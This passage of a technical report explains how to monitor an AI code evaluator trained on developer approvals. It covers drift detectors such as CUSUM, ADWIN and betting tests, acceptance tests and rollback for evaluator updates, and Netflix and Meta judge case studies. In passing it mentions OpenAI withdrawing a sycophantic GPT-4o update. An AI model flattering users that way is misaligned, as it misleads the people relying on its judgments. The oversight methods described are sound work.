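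Agreement between scores and approvals barely drops as the standard moves. In the earlier example with a feedback strength of 0.6, the persistent signal rose by 0.01 a week, and scores and approvals both eventually climbed by 0.025 a week. Each week's approval rate is then only 0.025 above the score the evaluator learned the weekend before. Ten weeks later, both have risen by 0.25 and the gap between them is still 0.025.

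*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger version of this in simulations where a model's predictions brought in more items that fitted them. A standard detector that relies on a rising error rate never detected the change, because the feedback lowered the error rate. Steady agreement with approvals is therefore not evidence that the standard has stayed the same, though a sudden fall in agreement still deserves investigation.

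### Error rates and the Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tests whether an error rate has risen above its best earlier level. Let p be the share of wrong verdicts among the t items since the last reset, and let σ = √(p(1 − p)/t) be its standard error. DDM stores the values p_min and σ_min from the moment when p + σ was lowest. It then gives

- a warning when p + σ ≥ p_min + 2σ_min,
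- an alarm when p + σ ≥ p_min + 3σ_min.

The main tuning choices are the multipliers 2 and 3 and the number of items to collect before testing begins, commonly 30. DDM reacts more slowly when the error rate has been stable for a long time. If the rate has been 10% for 1,000 items and then jumps to 15%, DDM alarms after about 700 more items, ignoring noise. If it has been 10% for 10,000 items, the alarm takes about 1,400 more, because the older items dilute the new errors.

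Khan and Sadaoui describe two successors that address this weakness. RDDM discards old items. EDDM measures the distance between successive errors instead of the error rate. It gives a warning when a statistic based on that distance falls below 95% of its best value and an alarm when it falls below 90%. Measuring distance helps EDDM find gradual changes but makes it more sensitive to noise.

### Cumulative sums

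A slow drift may never produce one clearly bad week, but it produces many slightly bad ones in a row. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds them up. Let z be this week's error minus the baseline error, measured in standard errors. Then

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k),

and the method alarms when S exceeds a threshold h. The slack k absorbs ordinary variation, and the maximum stops a good spell from building up credit that could hide a later decline.

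The slack should be half the shift that the operator wants to catch. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice detects a shift of that size soonest among all charts with the same rate of false alarms. The usual default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. To set the threshold, the statistics company SAS recommends looking at the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has.

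Suppose the company tests its evaluator on 300 anchor items a week. The baseline error is 10%, so the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 1.73 percentage points. The evaluator then drifts, and its error rises by half a percentage point a week. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no noise, the sum changes as follows.

| Week | Error on anchor items | Standard errors above baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
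| 1 | 10.5% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 12.0% | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 13.0% | 1.73 | 3.27 |
| 7 | 13.5% | 2.02 | 4.79 |
| 8 | 14.0% | 2.31 | 6.60 |

CUSUM raises an alarm in week 8. A test that looks at each week separately and waits for a rise of three standard errors doesn't raise one until week 11, when the error has reached 15.5%. If the anchor items are typical of the week's work and engineers repair the evaluator at once, the earlier alarm prevents about 1,500 wrong verdicts. Real data are noisy, so either alarm could easily come a week or two earlier or later.

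The comparison is fair to the single-week test because, by a standard approximation, this CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once in 940 weeks if nothing changed, and the single-week test about once in 740. Lowering h to 4 would bring the true alarm forward to week 7, but false alarms would come about once in 340 weeks. The software maker JMP describes a "head start", in which the sum begins above zero. Starting at 2.5 would bring the alarm forward to week 6, which could be useful just after a repair, when engineers are unsure whether it has worked.

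Page-Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, does not need a known baseline. It subtracts the running average of all observations so far, plus a small slack, from each new observation. It adds up the results and alarms when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. This is convenient for a new evaluator, but a slow drift also raises the running average, which delays the alarm. Page-Hinkley would alarm in week 13 if the company started it in the week the drift began, with the same slack and threshold. A long stable history before the drift would shorten the delay.

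### Using the same items again

The standard error of 1.73 points assumes a fresh random sample of 300 items each week. If the company reuses the same 300, an unchanged evaluator that always gives the same answer to the same item will have the same measured error every week. For a retrained evaluator, the relevant noise is the variation that retraining introduces. Engineers can measure this by retraining several times on the same log with different random settings and comparing the results on the anchor set.

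If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, CUSUM and the single-week test would both alarm in week 5 of the example, since CUSUM has little advantage when the drift is large compared with the noise. Successive versions share much of their training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated, which will make false alarms more frequent than the formulas predict.

Reusing items also makes an inaccurate baseline more harmful. Suppose these 300 items are slightly harder than average, and the unchanged evaluator gets 11.7% of them wrong. If engineers enter 10% as the baseline, CUSUM adds the same excess to its sum every week and raises a false alarm in week 11. The baseline should therefore be the first evaluator's error rate on these same items. Alternatively, engineers can label a pool of about 3,000 items and draw 300 at random each week, which nearly restores the original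 calculation but requires ten times as many labels.

### Adaptive windows

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, looks for a change without a baseline or a fixed time scale. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error of the two parts differs by more than

ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4n/δ) ),

it signals a change and drops the oldest results, as the documentation of the software library Menelaus explains. Here n is the number of results in the window, and m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. The user sets only δ, which controls how readily the method alarms. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms and longer delays.

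This form of the test is cautious. With δ = 0.002, a common default, and two parts of 1,000 results each, the averages must differ by 12 percentage points to trigger an alarm. After a year of steady results on 300 anchor items a week, ADWIN would not detect the half-point weekly drift until its 17th week. Many implementations use a tighter limit that accounts for the variance of the errors, and would raise an alarm several weeks sooner.

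ADWIN can track any number. According to cefet-rj-dal's documentation for its heimdall software package, ADWIN finds virtual drift when it monitors an input feature and can find real drift when it monitors errors. The company could run it on the average length of submitted changes as well as on anchor errors. An alarm on length alone would mean that the agents' work has changed, which may be harmless.

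### How the detectors compare

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods on six artificial data streams, where they knew when the changes happened, and two real ones, on electricity prices and network traffic. After an alarm, the system retrained a simple classifier on recent data. They measured the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. The table gives the range of average AUCs within each family of methods when the classifier was a type of decision tree.

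| Family | Sudden changes | Gradual changes | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-chart methods, including RDDM and EDDM | 0.58–0.69 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Window methods, including ADWIN | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Ensembles of several classifiers | 0.72–0.94 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.73–0.88 |

The control-chart and window methods score almost the same, so these results give an operator little reason to prefer one to the other. The scores measure the retrained classifier rather than the alarms, so they do not show which detector is quickest or raises the fewest false alarms. On four of the artificial streams, most of the single classifiers scored close to 0.5, no better than chance, so poor retraining may have masked differences between detectors. The comparison leaves out DDM and Page-Hinkley themselves. Two unrelated methods, FTDD and KSWIN, have identical real-data scores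 in every column, which may be a copying error.

Ensembles did best because they keep adapting by adding, reweighting or replacing their members. This may not be an advantage for an evaluator trained on approvals, because the system that follows the latest labels most closely would also be the most influenced by approvals that developers gave in a hurry.

Pham and colleagues ran the Page-Hinkley test with every correct label on three data sets with known concept drift. All its alarms were correct, but on two of the data sets it detected only half of the changes. A Page-Hinkley alarm is therefore worth taking seriously, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the standard is stable.

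### Tests that engineers can check every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single look at the data. An engineer who repeats it after every new result will almost certainly see a false alarm eventually. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this problem in a common way of monitoring AI judges, which is to compare a judge with human labels over a rolling window and repeat the test at the 5% level whenever a result arrives. In streams where nothing changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one data set and 67% on another.

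Li's alternative uses a sequence of bets. In a simplified version for the code evaluator, start with a stake of 1 and test randomly drawn anchor items one at a time. Multiply the stake by

1 + λ(x − 0.10),

where x is 1 if the evaluator's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. With λ = 0.556, a wrong verdict multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a right one by 0.944. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone looks. If the error rate has risen to 15%, the stake tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 250 items.

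The random draws also deal with repeated items, because an unchanged evaluator has the same expected error on each draw from the set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) models the dependence that arises in a related problem, where a test repeatedly compares new data with one fixed sample.

Li tested the betting method on 60 simulated streams per data set, each with 1,200 items and a change of judge after item 300. At every fifth item, the current judge rescored one of 200 human-labelled anchors. On one data set, the method detected a real switch to a more lenient version of Gemini in 97% of streams, with false alarms in 3%. A carefully calibrated Page-Hinkley test detected the switch in only 8% of streams, with false alarms in 8%. The betting method took a median of 498 items, or about 100 anchor checks, to detect the switch.

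A second test in the same system tracked the judge's scores for new work, so a stricter judge could make the work seem worse. Li's rule attributes a drop in scores to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the second test's alarm or within a set waiting period after it. This works only if the anchor checks are frequent enough. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the work in 48 of 60 streams in which an artificial change had made only the judge stricter. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, it made no such mistake. When a real change of instructions made the judge stricter, the rule was right in 110 of 120 streams with a waiting period of 300 items.

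Li's judges changed suddenly and had not learned from approvals, so these results do not show how soon the method would catch a slow drift. Testing the hypothesis of "no change" also suits a rented model better than a retrained one, because each Monday's evaluator differs a little from the last and a sensitive enough test will eventually detect that. The company should instead test whether the error exceeds the baseline by more than it can tolerate, such as one percentage point.

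### Detecting change with few labels

An anchor set cannot reveal mistakes on kinds of work that did not exist when experts labelled it. To find those mistakes, the company must label some new items, and several recent methods reduce the number needed.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels guessed by another model. Suppose a second model checks 1,500 new code changes and disagrees with the evaluator on 12% of them. Experts check another 100 and find 15 evaluator mistakes, while the second model finds only 10 in the same 100. The evaluator's estimated error rate is then 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. The expert labels remove the second model's bias on average, and its many guesses reduce the noise in the estimate if they are accurate enough.

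In one of their experiments, a language model's questions became harder over time. Each step supplied one true label and 15 guessed ones. The average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. This gain in speed was small, but it was larger when the second model was more accurate. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which most operators would find too high. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) instead combines labelled and unlabelled data in a betting test.

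Pham and colleagues use a different method, CDSeer, which groups recent items into clusters, has experts label one item from each, and spreads those labels to similar items. It trains a new "inspector" model on the labeled items, then uses Page-Hinkley to test whether the inspector's predictions have begun to differ from the deployed model's. Experts labeled only 0.6% to 0.8% of the items, which for the coding company would be 60 to 80 changes a week. On the three data sets with known concept drift, CDSeer detected 80% to 100% of the drifts, but between 29% and 52% of its alarms were false.

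The method relies on similar items having the same label, which is doubtful for code, where a single character can separate a correct change from a dangerous one. In both methods, the few true labels must also come from experts rather than ordinary approvals, or the test would again measure agreement with approvals.

### Telling self-caused change from outside change

Suppose a detector shows that agents are submitting more short changes than before. The evaluator may have encouraged this by scoring short changes highly, or the company may be fixing more small bugs this season. Both explanations produce the same trend, so passive observation cannot reliably separate them. To do that, engineers can run an experiment in which they vary the scores on a schedule unrelated to outside events.

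Gower-Winter and colleagues built such an experiment, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, for models that sort items into classes. It works as follows.

1. Divide the range of one input feature, such as the length of a code change, into blocks. Ignore the real model and predict "good" for every item in one block, "bad" for every item in the next, and so on.
2. After a fixed number of items, the trial length, swap the two predictions. Keep swapping for the whole experiment.
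3. Within each trial, compare the first items with the last and calculate how much more or less common each class has become. Do this separately where the imposed predictions were correct and where they were wrong.
4. Use a rank test (the Mann-Whitney test) to see whether the two groups of results differ. If they do, predictions are influencing which items arrive.

An outside trend would continue when the predictions swap, whereas a self-caused trend should follow the swaps.

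Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on artificial streams of 100,000 items, usually with swaps every 1,000. It usually detected moderate or strong feedback, and longer trials helped. Sudden outside changes did little harm to detection unless they came more often than the swaps. The researchers then added artificial feedback to three real data sets. The method detected feedback almost perfectly in the water-quality and loan-application data, except when the feedback was weakest, but it failed completely on the credit-card fraud data, where only 0.17% of the items were fraudulent.

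The test's nominal false-alarm rate was 1%, but in some experiments without feedback the actual rate was as high as 20%. An outside trend can also cause a false alarm if it happens to move a cluster of items from one block to another during a trial.

The method worked best when the board completely replaced the real model. At one level of feedback, detection fell from 100% to 58% when a model that created its own feedback handled a quarter of the items, and to 4% when it handled half. The model had already pushed the stream close to a stable point, where nothing more was changing. A company that waits until its evaluator has settled would therefore find little with this method, even if the evaluator had caused most of the earlier change.

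It would also be slow for code. Agents respond to scores mainly through training, so each trial would have to last until they had trained on the new scores. If that took two weeks, the 100 trials of the standard experiment would last almost four years. Even with a perfectly clean effect, reaching the 1% level would take five trials, or ten weeks. The company also could not let an arbitrary pattern decide which changes merge, so it would have to apply the board only to the scores it uses for training agents and accept that some of the training would be wrong.

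A gentler experiment can measure the influence of scores on developers. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) propose adding a little random noise to each prediction and measuring whether later predictions follow it. The noise is unrelated to anything else in the system, so any response to it must be feedback. They piloted the method on a predictive system in a search engine.

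The company could add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the scores that developers see, while still using the original scores to decide what to merge. The slope of approvals against the noise then estimates the feedback strength c. With 4,000 reviews a week, its standard error is about 0.15 after one week and 0.05 after nine, so one week would be enough to detect a true value of 0.6. Unlike the estimate from three successive evaluators, this one stays valid if the quality of the work changes between weeks. But small noise shows only how developers respond to small differences in score. If they react sharply when a score crosses 0.80, for example, the average slope will describe few of their decisions well.

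### Comparing the evaluator, the approvers and a panel

An alarm on the anchor set shows that the evaluator has moved, but not whether it moved alone. To help find out, the company can compare verdicts from the current evaluator, from current approvers who judge without seeing scores or descriptions, and from a panel of experts who do not normally review the agents' work. All three judge the same items, some old ones from the anchor set and some new ones from recent weeks. In the table, "agree" means that two of them agree about as often as they did when the company set up the comparison, since even careful people disagree on some items.

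| Old items | New items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree with each other and with the original labels | All three agree | No sign of movement, though all three may share a blind spot |
| Evaluator differs; approvers and panel agree | Same pattern | The evaluator has moved alone, perhaps through a faulty update or a change in the underlying model |
| Evaluator and approvers agree; panel differs | Same pattern | The approvers' standard has moved and the evaluator has followed |
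| Approvers differ; evaluator and panel agree | Same pattern | The approvers have changed, but the evaluator has not yet learned from it |
| All three agree | Evaluator differs; approvers and panel agree | The evaluator has not learned to judge a new kind of work |
| All three agree | Evaluator and approvers agree; panel differs | A new kind of work misleads the approvers, and the evaluator has learned their mistake |
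| All three agree with each other but not with the original labels | All three agree | The intended standard has changed, and the anchor labels are out of date |
| All three differ | All three differ | The criteria are unclear, and experts need to settle them first |

Items that the same approvers have already judged are especially useful, like the research idea that scientists unknowingly rated twice. If the approvers now accept a change they rejected in March, the work itself cannot explain the different decision.

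The earlier test for deference can also help identify the cause. Hiding the scores should help if developers have become more lenient only when they see them, but it will not undo the change if developers are just as lenient without them.

Small samples can easily produce one of these patterns by chance. If approvers and panel disagreed on 12% of 300 items at the start and disagree on 18% of another 300 now, the difference is only about two standard errors. The company should repeat such a comparison before acting on it, unless the disputed items include serious security faults.

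The panel can also be wrong. Li warns that an anchor alarm becomes harder to interpret if the real standard has changed since people labelled the anchors, and recommends relabelling them periodically. A panel that rarely works with the company's code may also miss something the developers have learned, and so apply an outdated standard. Later outcomes can help settle the dispute. If changes that only the developers approve cause more failures than changes that both approve, the panel is probably right.

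## When to accept, delay or reverse an update

A drift alarm goes off after the evaluator has already changed. A company can catch many bad updates sooner by testing each new version before it replaces the current one, and can limit the harm from the rest by making sure it can restore an earlier version.

### The steps for one update

The coding company could handle each proposed version of its evaluator, or candidate, as follows.

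1. Freeze the candidate, so that nothing about it changes during the test.
2. Score it on the anchor set, overall and for each important kind of code change.
3. Run the current version on the same items and list every verdict on which the two differ.
4. Have people read these reversals without knowing which version gave which verdict.
5. Release the candidate to a small random share of the work.
6. Keep the old version ready to take over again.

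Freezing covers everything that can affect a verdict, including the rubric, the stored cases, the merge threshold and the version of any rented model. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats updates to AI agents like software releases, allows one official version at a time and one candidate per round. Testing a single candidate matters because, when several are tested, the one that scores best on the anchor set is often just the luckiest. If engineers adjust a candidate after seeing its result, it counts as a new candidate and they must start again.

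An update can also come from outside. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model version, the prompt or the underlying documents change. It also recommends documenting how the company evaluated each update before accepting it or rolling it back.

### Scoring without wearing out the anchor set

The obvious rule is to accept any candidate that scores higher than the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that solved maths problems under an editable prompt. Another model proposed one edit per round, and each run included one edit known to help a great deal. The rule accepted about three edits per run when it was applied to the same 40 problems every round, and 30% to 42% of the accepted edits brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems.

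A stricter rule, a betting test like the one Li used to monitor judges, accepted only the useful edit. The stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever the candidate is right and the current version is wrong, and halves in the opposite case. The candidate replaces the current version if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight improvements. A candidate that is no better has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. That limit applies to each candidate separately, so an operator who tests 40 useless candidates could accept up to two on average.

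Reusing the anchor set also risks overfitting to it, because engineers who learn each result will tend to build the next candidate around that result, even if they never see the items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this risk and gives a method to prevent it. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how many labels an operator needs if developers learn only whether each candidate passed. Measuring the accuracy of 32 successive candidates with 99.99% reliability takes 6,279 labels for a margin of five percentage points and about 157,000 for a margin of one point. By the same formula, 300 anchor items would guarantee accuracy only to within about 20 points, even at 95% reliability.

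Those are worst-case figures, and comparing two versions on the same items usually needs far fewer labels. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count only the items on which the versions differ and calculate how likely such a lopsided split would be if each difference were equally likely to favor either version. They tested this rule over runs of 200 rounds, in which a language model kept modifying a classifier and reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 items. Their rule accepted no false improvements, whereas up to 20.7% of the modifications accepted under other rules were not real improvements. Final accuracy under their rule was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

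The rule of Sun and colleagues covers a whole run, so it becomes very strict. With one candidate a week and a 5% error budget, the tenth decision after two acceptances needs a result that chance would produce about once in a million, which means at least 20 reversals, all of them improvements. A modest retraining would almost never achieve this on 300 items, which is a reason to update monthly instead of weekly, or to draw the test items from a larger pool. Renggli and colleagues also limit how many times a test set can be used. Once a set reaches that limit, their system signals that a new one is needed, and developers can use the old one for their own testing.

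### Reading the reversals

A reversal is a fix if the candidate corrects a mistake and a break if it replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one. A candidate can improve the total score and still cause many breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied AI judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, keeping the instructions fixed and replacing only the model. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, exact agreement with human grades rose from about 23% to between 36% and 41% on two test sets, but 6.7% of the verdicts went from right to wrong, more than a quarter of those Llama 3 had got right.

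When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the figure was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as over a quarter of the older model's correct verdicts. But agreement fell by about 21 percentage points, which is possible only if 28.0% is a share of all verdicts. On that reading, almost half of the correct verdicts became wrong. Small updates did much less damage. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 turned 2.3% of verdicts from correct to wrong, and weekly retraining is probably closer to that case.

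Software that could pick out the likely breaks would save time. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved. The best signal depended on the task and the pair of models, and combining signals rarely helped. The result may not carry over exactly to evaluators, because the models were answering questions and writing code rather than judging, and some of the code tests had fewer than 20 breaks per pair. For now, though, people have to read the reversals. An anchor set of 300 might produce 20 or 30, which would take an afternoon to read.

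The readers should ask whether the candidate's reason fits the intended standard. Yu and colleagues used a Gemini model to sort several thousand breaks by cause, and checked 50 by hand. With a simple prompt, 31.3% of the breaks came from fixating on one keyword or side topic. With a detailed rubric, 18.3% came from sound reasoning followed by a score that contradicted it. A reader who finds many such contradictions should suspect a fault in the scoring format before a change of standard.

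Engineers who study reversals in the anchor set will learn its contents, so the set will no longer be private. To prevent this, the company can have a separate panel read those reversals and tell the engineers only whether the candidate passed. The engineers can still learn what went wrong by reading reversals in a sample of recent work outside the anchor set.

### Partial release and rollback

Stored items cannot show how developers and agents will respond to the candidate's scores. To find out, the company could use the candidate to score changes in a random tenth of its repositories. About 600 of those changes would merge unread each week. If 12% of such changes normally have to be undone, chance would move the weekly figure by about 1.3 percentage points, and by more if changes in the same repository tend to fail together. A week of partial release would therefore reveal large errors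 but not slow drift. Many failures also take months to appear, so reviewing a random sample of the merged changes would give evidence sooner.

OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days, but a company can reverse an update only if the old version still runs. For an evaluator, that means keeping everything listed under freezing. A company that rents its model should also check how long the vendor will keep the old version available.

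Restoring the old evaluator does not undo the new one's effects. The changes the new one merged are still in the code, developers saw its scores when they gave approvals, and agents may have trained on those scores. The company should record the evaluator's version with each approval so that engineers can leave the affected approvals out of later training. It may also have to restore earlier versions of the agents, because the current ones can keep behavior they learned from the withdrawn evaluator.

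Reversing an update can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would have done this to 21.8% of all verdicts. If the new version is better overall but judges one kind of change poorly, the company can send only that kind to the old version. Sheng and Lu demonstrate a similar fallback for individual items that look risky, though only as a proof of concept.

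A candidate can go ahead if its fixes clearly outnumber its breaks and it stays above a set minimum on every important kind of change. If there are too few reversals to tell, the company should keep the current version and label more items, because a week's delay usually does little harm. Once a released version starts merging dangerous changes, the company should roll it back without waiting for statistical certainty.

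### Pulling toward the last version or a fixed reference

Engineers can also limit how far each update moves the evaluator. Hardt's penalty pulls scores toward zero, and the same formula can be extended to any target v. Engineers then choose the new score a to minimise

(a − s − c · f)² + d · (a − v)²,

which gives

new score = (s + c · f + d · v) / (1 + d).

With d = 1, this is the average of the target and the score that retraining alone would give. Hardt does not compare targets, but the comparison takes only a few lines.

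If the target is the previous version, v equals f. Each round multiplies the error by (c + d)/(1 + d), and the stable point stays at s/(1 − c) because the pull vanishes once the score stops moving. If the target is a fixed reference r, such as the score from an evaluator that experts have checked, each round multiplies the error by c/(1 + d), and the stable point moves to (s + d · r)/(1 + d − c).

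The table uses d = 1. The columns for c = 0.6 assume s = 0.3 and a reference of 0.40. The last column is in log-odds.

| Pull | Error kept each round, c = 0.6 | Stable point, c = 0.6 | Error kept each round, c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.75 | 110% |
| Toward the previous version | 80% | 0.75 | 105% |
| Toward a fixed reference | 30% | 0.50 | 55% |

At c = 0.6, a pull toward the previous version only delays convergence to the same prediction. After five rounds, 33% of the initial error remains, compared with 8% without the pull. At c = 1.1, the pull slows the runaway but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example that began with a 50% chance of approval, the prediction reaches 87% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, whereas without the pull it reached 99% after ten. A stronger pull would not stop it either, because (c + d)/(1 + d) is below 1 only when c is. Pulling toward a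 fixed reference of 50% instead would hold the prediction at 58%.

Pulling an update toward earlier versions does help when scores swing back and forth. At c = −1.2, retraining alone makes the swings grow by 20% each round, while averaging with the previous version cuts them to a tenth of their size each round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves more generally that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

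The fixed reference can make the evaluator permanently worse. This happens if developers who see no scores approve 75% of these changes and are right to do so. If they rightly approve 30%, then 0.50 is closer to the truth than 0.75.

Similarly, an acceptance test can compare each update with the previous version or with the starting version. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studied AI systems that repeatedly revise themselves and are judged on several categories of task. Suppose the company lets each update lose up to two percentage points of accuracy on any one kind of change, compared with the previous version. After ten updates, accuracy on short changes without tests could fall by 20 points, even if overall accuracy rose every time. Comparing every update with the starting version would limit the total loss to two points, plus an allowance for measurement error.

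In simulations where gains in one category often hurt another, the check against the previous version let some category fall by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs, compared with under 1% for the check against the starting version. Hamm and Zhang also ran the test with a real language model, but each run accepted only about four updates under the previous-version check, too few for losses to build up. In the language model runs with no check on categories, 13 of 30 used a prompt at some point that had lost more than 20 points in one category. None of the 13 still showed the loss at the end, so testing only the final prompt would have missed all of them.

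The stricter starting-version check slows progress. Average accuracy rose by 37 points with this check and by 44 points when any apparent improvement was enough to accept an update. The guarantee also requires a fixed way of grading. For a learning evaluator, the experts' anchor labels provide this, so the guarantee holds only until someone revises those labels.

### Two judges in production

Two accounts from 2026 describe how companies maintain judges in use. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports on judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Each had to meet three criteria, and the generator could revise a rejected explanation up to three times before the system dropped it.

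The team began with about 900 labelled examples. A language model analysed the judge's mistakes to improve a rubric, counting correct rejections made for the wrong reason as mistakes. People then labelled about 300 new explanations each week, drawn from those that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed. At least three raters judged each explanation, and the majority verdict became the correct label. An alert would go off if the judge's agreement with those labels fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. A new rubric would then need manual approval, and the team would keep the old one for rollback.

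This alert allows for weeks in which the work is hard to judge, but it can become too loose. If three raters match the majority 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, the judge must reach 80%. If they match it 95%, 80% and 65% of the time, the judge needs only 50%. The team also adds the weekly labels to the judge's training data, so they cannot serve as a permanent anchor set. When experts revise the guidelines, raters and judges both adopt the change, so agreement between them cannot show whether the new guidelines are better.

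In a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members, those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than those who saw none. Sessions that ended in successful viewing rose by 0.3%, and both differences were statistically significant. These results support showing explanations, but they don't show whether updating the judge helps, because no group had a frozen or unmaintained judge. The judge also stayed within its limits every week, so the retuning process never ran in live use.

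*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that assess whole conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents. A judge and a human reviewer first label a conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. Meta uses the resulting labels to renew several tiers of reference sets, on which it tests the human reviewers, sometimes without warning. It tests new versions of the judge on a separate, static set that experts have checked.

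Luo and Gao's main measure is the net detection rate, which is the share of real failures a judge detects minus the share of non-failures it wrongly flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. At the first audit, after the judges had been in production for more than a year, the rate was −0.022 for failures caused by the agent and 0.299 for failures caused by missing business information. Three audits later, the rates were 0.550 and 0.686. At a rate of 0.550, a true fall of ten percentage points in failures would appear as a fall of 5.5 points.

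On task completion, the judge and reviewers together were 82.1% accurate for one agent, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for people alone. For another agent, the figures were 81.7%, 75.0% and 75.0%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error. They report that progress levelled off for ten weeks after the main period of improvement. After that, the reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the audit labels. They treat this as a failure of the measurement, because it could no longer show how accurate the reviewers were.

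The study cannot show which change helped, because it had no comparison group and the team changed judges, guidelines and reviewer training during the same period. The reference labels also changed. Luo and Gao do not report whether customers got better service. Neither Netflix's account nor Meta's shows that a maintained judge leads to better results than a frozen one. Netflix measured effects on users but never had to update its judge during the experiment. Meta updated its judges repeatedly but measured only their agreement with audited labels.

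### Whose standard the anchor set keeps

One objection to an anchor set is that it creates the lock-in it is meant to prevent, because every later evaluator has to satisfy the items and labels its makers chose. The formula supports this objection. With c = 0.6 and d = 1, the stable point lies five-sevenths of the way from where retraining would have settled to the reference, however many approvals arrive. The makers may also have been wrong, or may not have known their criteria until they had graded more work, as Shankar and colleagues found.

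The standard should change only when people decide to change it. Without an anchor set, it changes anyway, in steps too small for anyone to notice. The company could schedule a revision every quarter and allow urgent ones, for instance when the security team bans a library.

The people who revise the labels should not have seen the evaluator's verdicts, because these could influence their labels, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. They should also regrade a random selection of items, not only those where the evaluator disagrees with the label. Suppose 12 of the 300 labels are wrong, and the evaluator makes the same mistake on six of them. Rechecking only disagreements can reveal the six errors where the evaluator was right but not the six it shares, so every correction would move the anchor set toward the evaluator.

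The old and new test sets need to overlap so that the company can tell a harder test from a worse evaluator. Suppose it retires 100 items, adds 100 new ones and keeps 200. An unchanged evaluator gets 30 of the 300 items in the old set wrong and 42 of the 300 in the new set, so its error rate rises from 10% to 14%. On the 200 shared items, it gets 20 wrong by the old labels and 22 by the revised ones. Two of the 12 extra errors therefore come from the revised labels, and the other ten from the new items being harder than the retired ones. The company can give the retired items to its engineers.

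Each revision also gives the evaluator a new starting point. If the company allows accuracy on one kind of change to fall two points from each quarter's starting version, it could fall eight points in a year. Keeping perhaps 50 test items permanently would help reveal this, although such a small set would detect only large changes.

Finally, the company should record a reason for every changed label. The reason might be that the old label was a slip, that a rule has changed, or that the experts had overlooked a criterion. "Developers now approve these" is not enough, because developers may have become more lenient. If the reason is that untested short changes have proved safe, the record should include the failure rates that support it. A later panel can then check the reason and restore the old label if the reason was wrong.

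### A worked decision

One weekend in September, the coding company's engineers train a new candidate. It agrees with developers on 88% of the approvals kept out of its training, compared with 84% for the current version. But it gets 258 of the 300 anchor items right, compared with 270 for the current version.

The two versions differ on 24 anchor items, of which the candidate fixes six and breaks 18. If each difference were a coin toss, 18 or more breaks would occur about 1.1% of the time. Thirteen of the breaks are on short changes without tests. The anchor set has 30 such changes, and the current version gets 27 right while the candidate gets 14. On the other 270 items, the candidate gets one more right than the current version, so the problem is almost entirely with short changes that lack tests.

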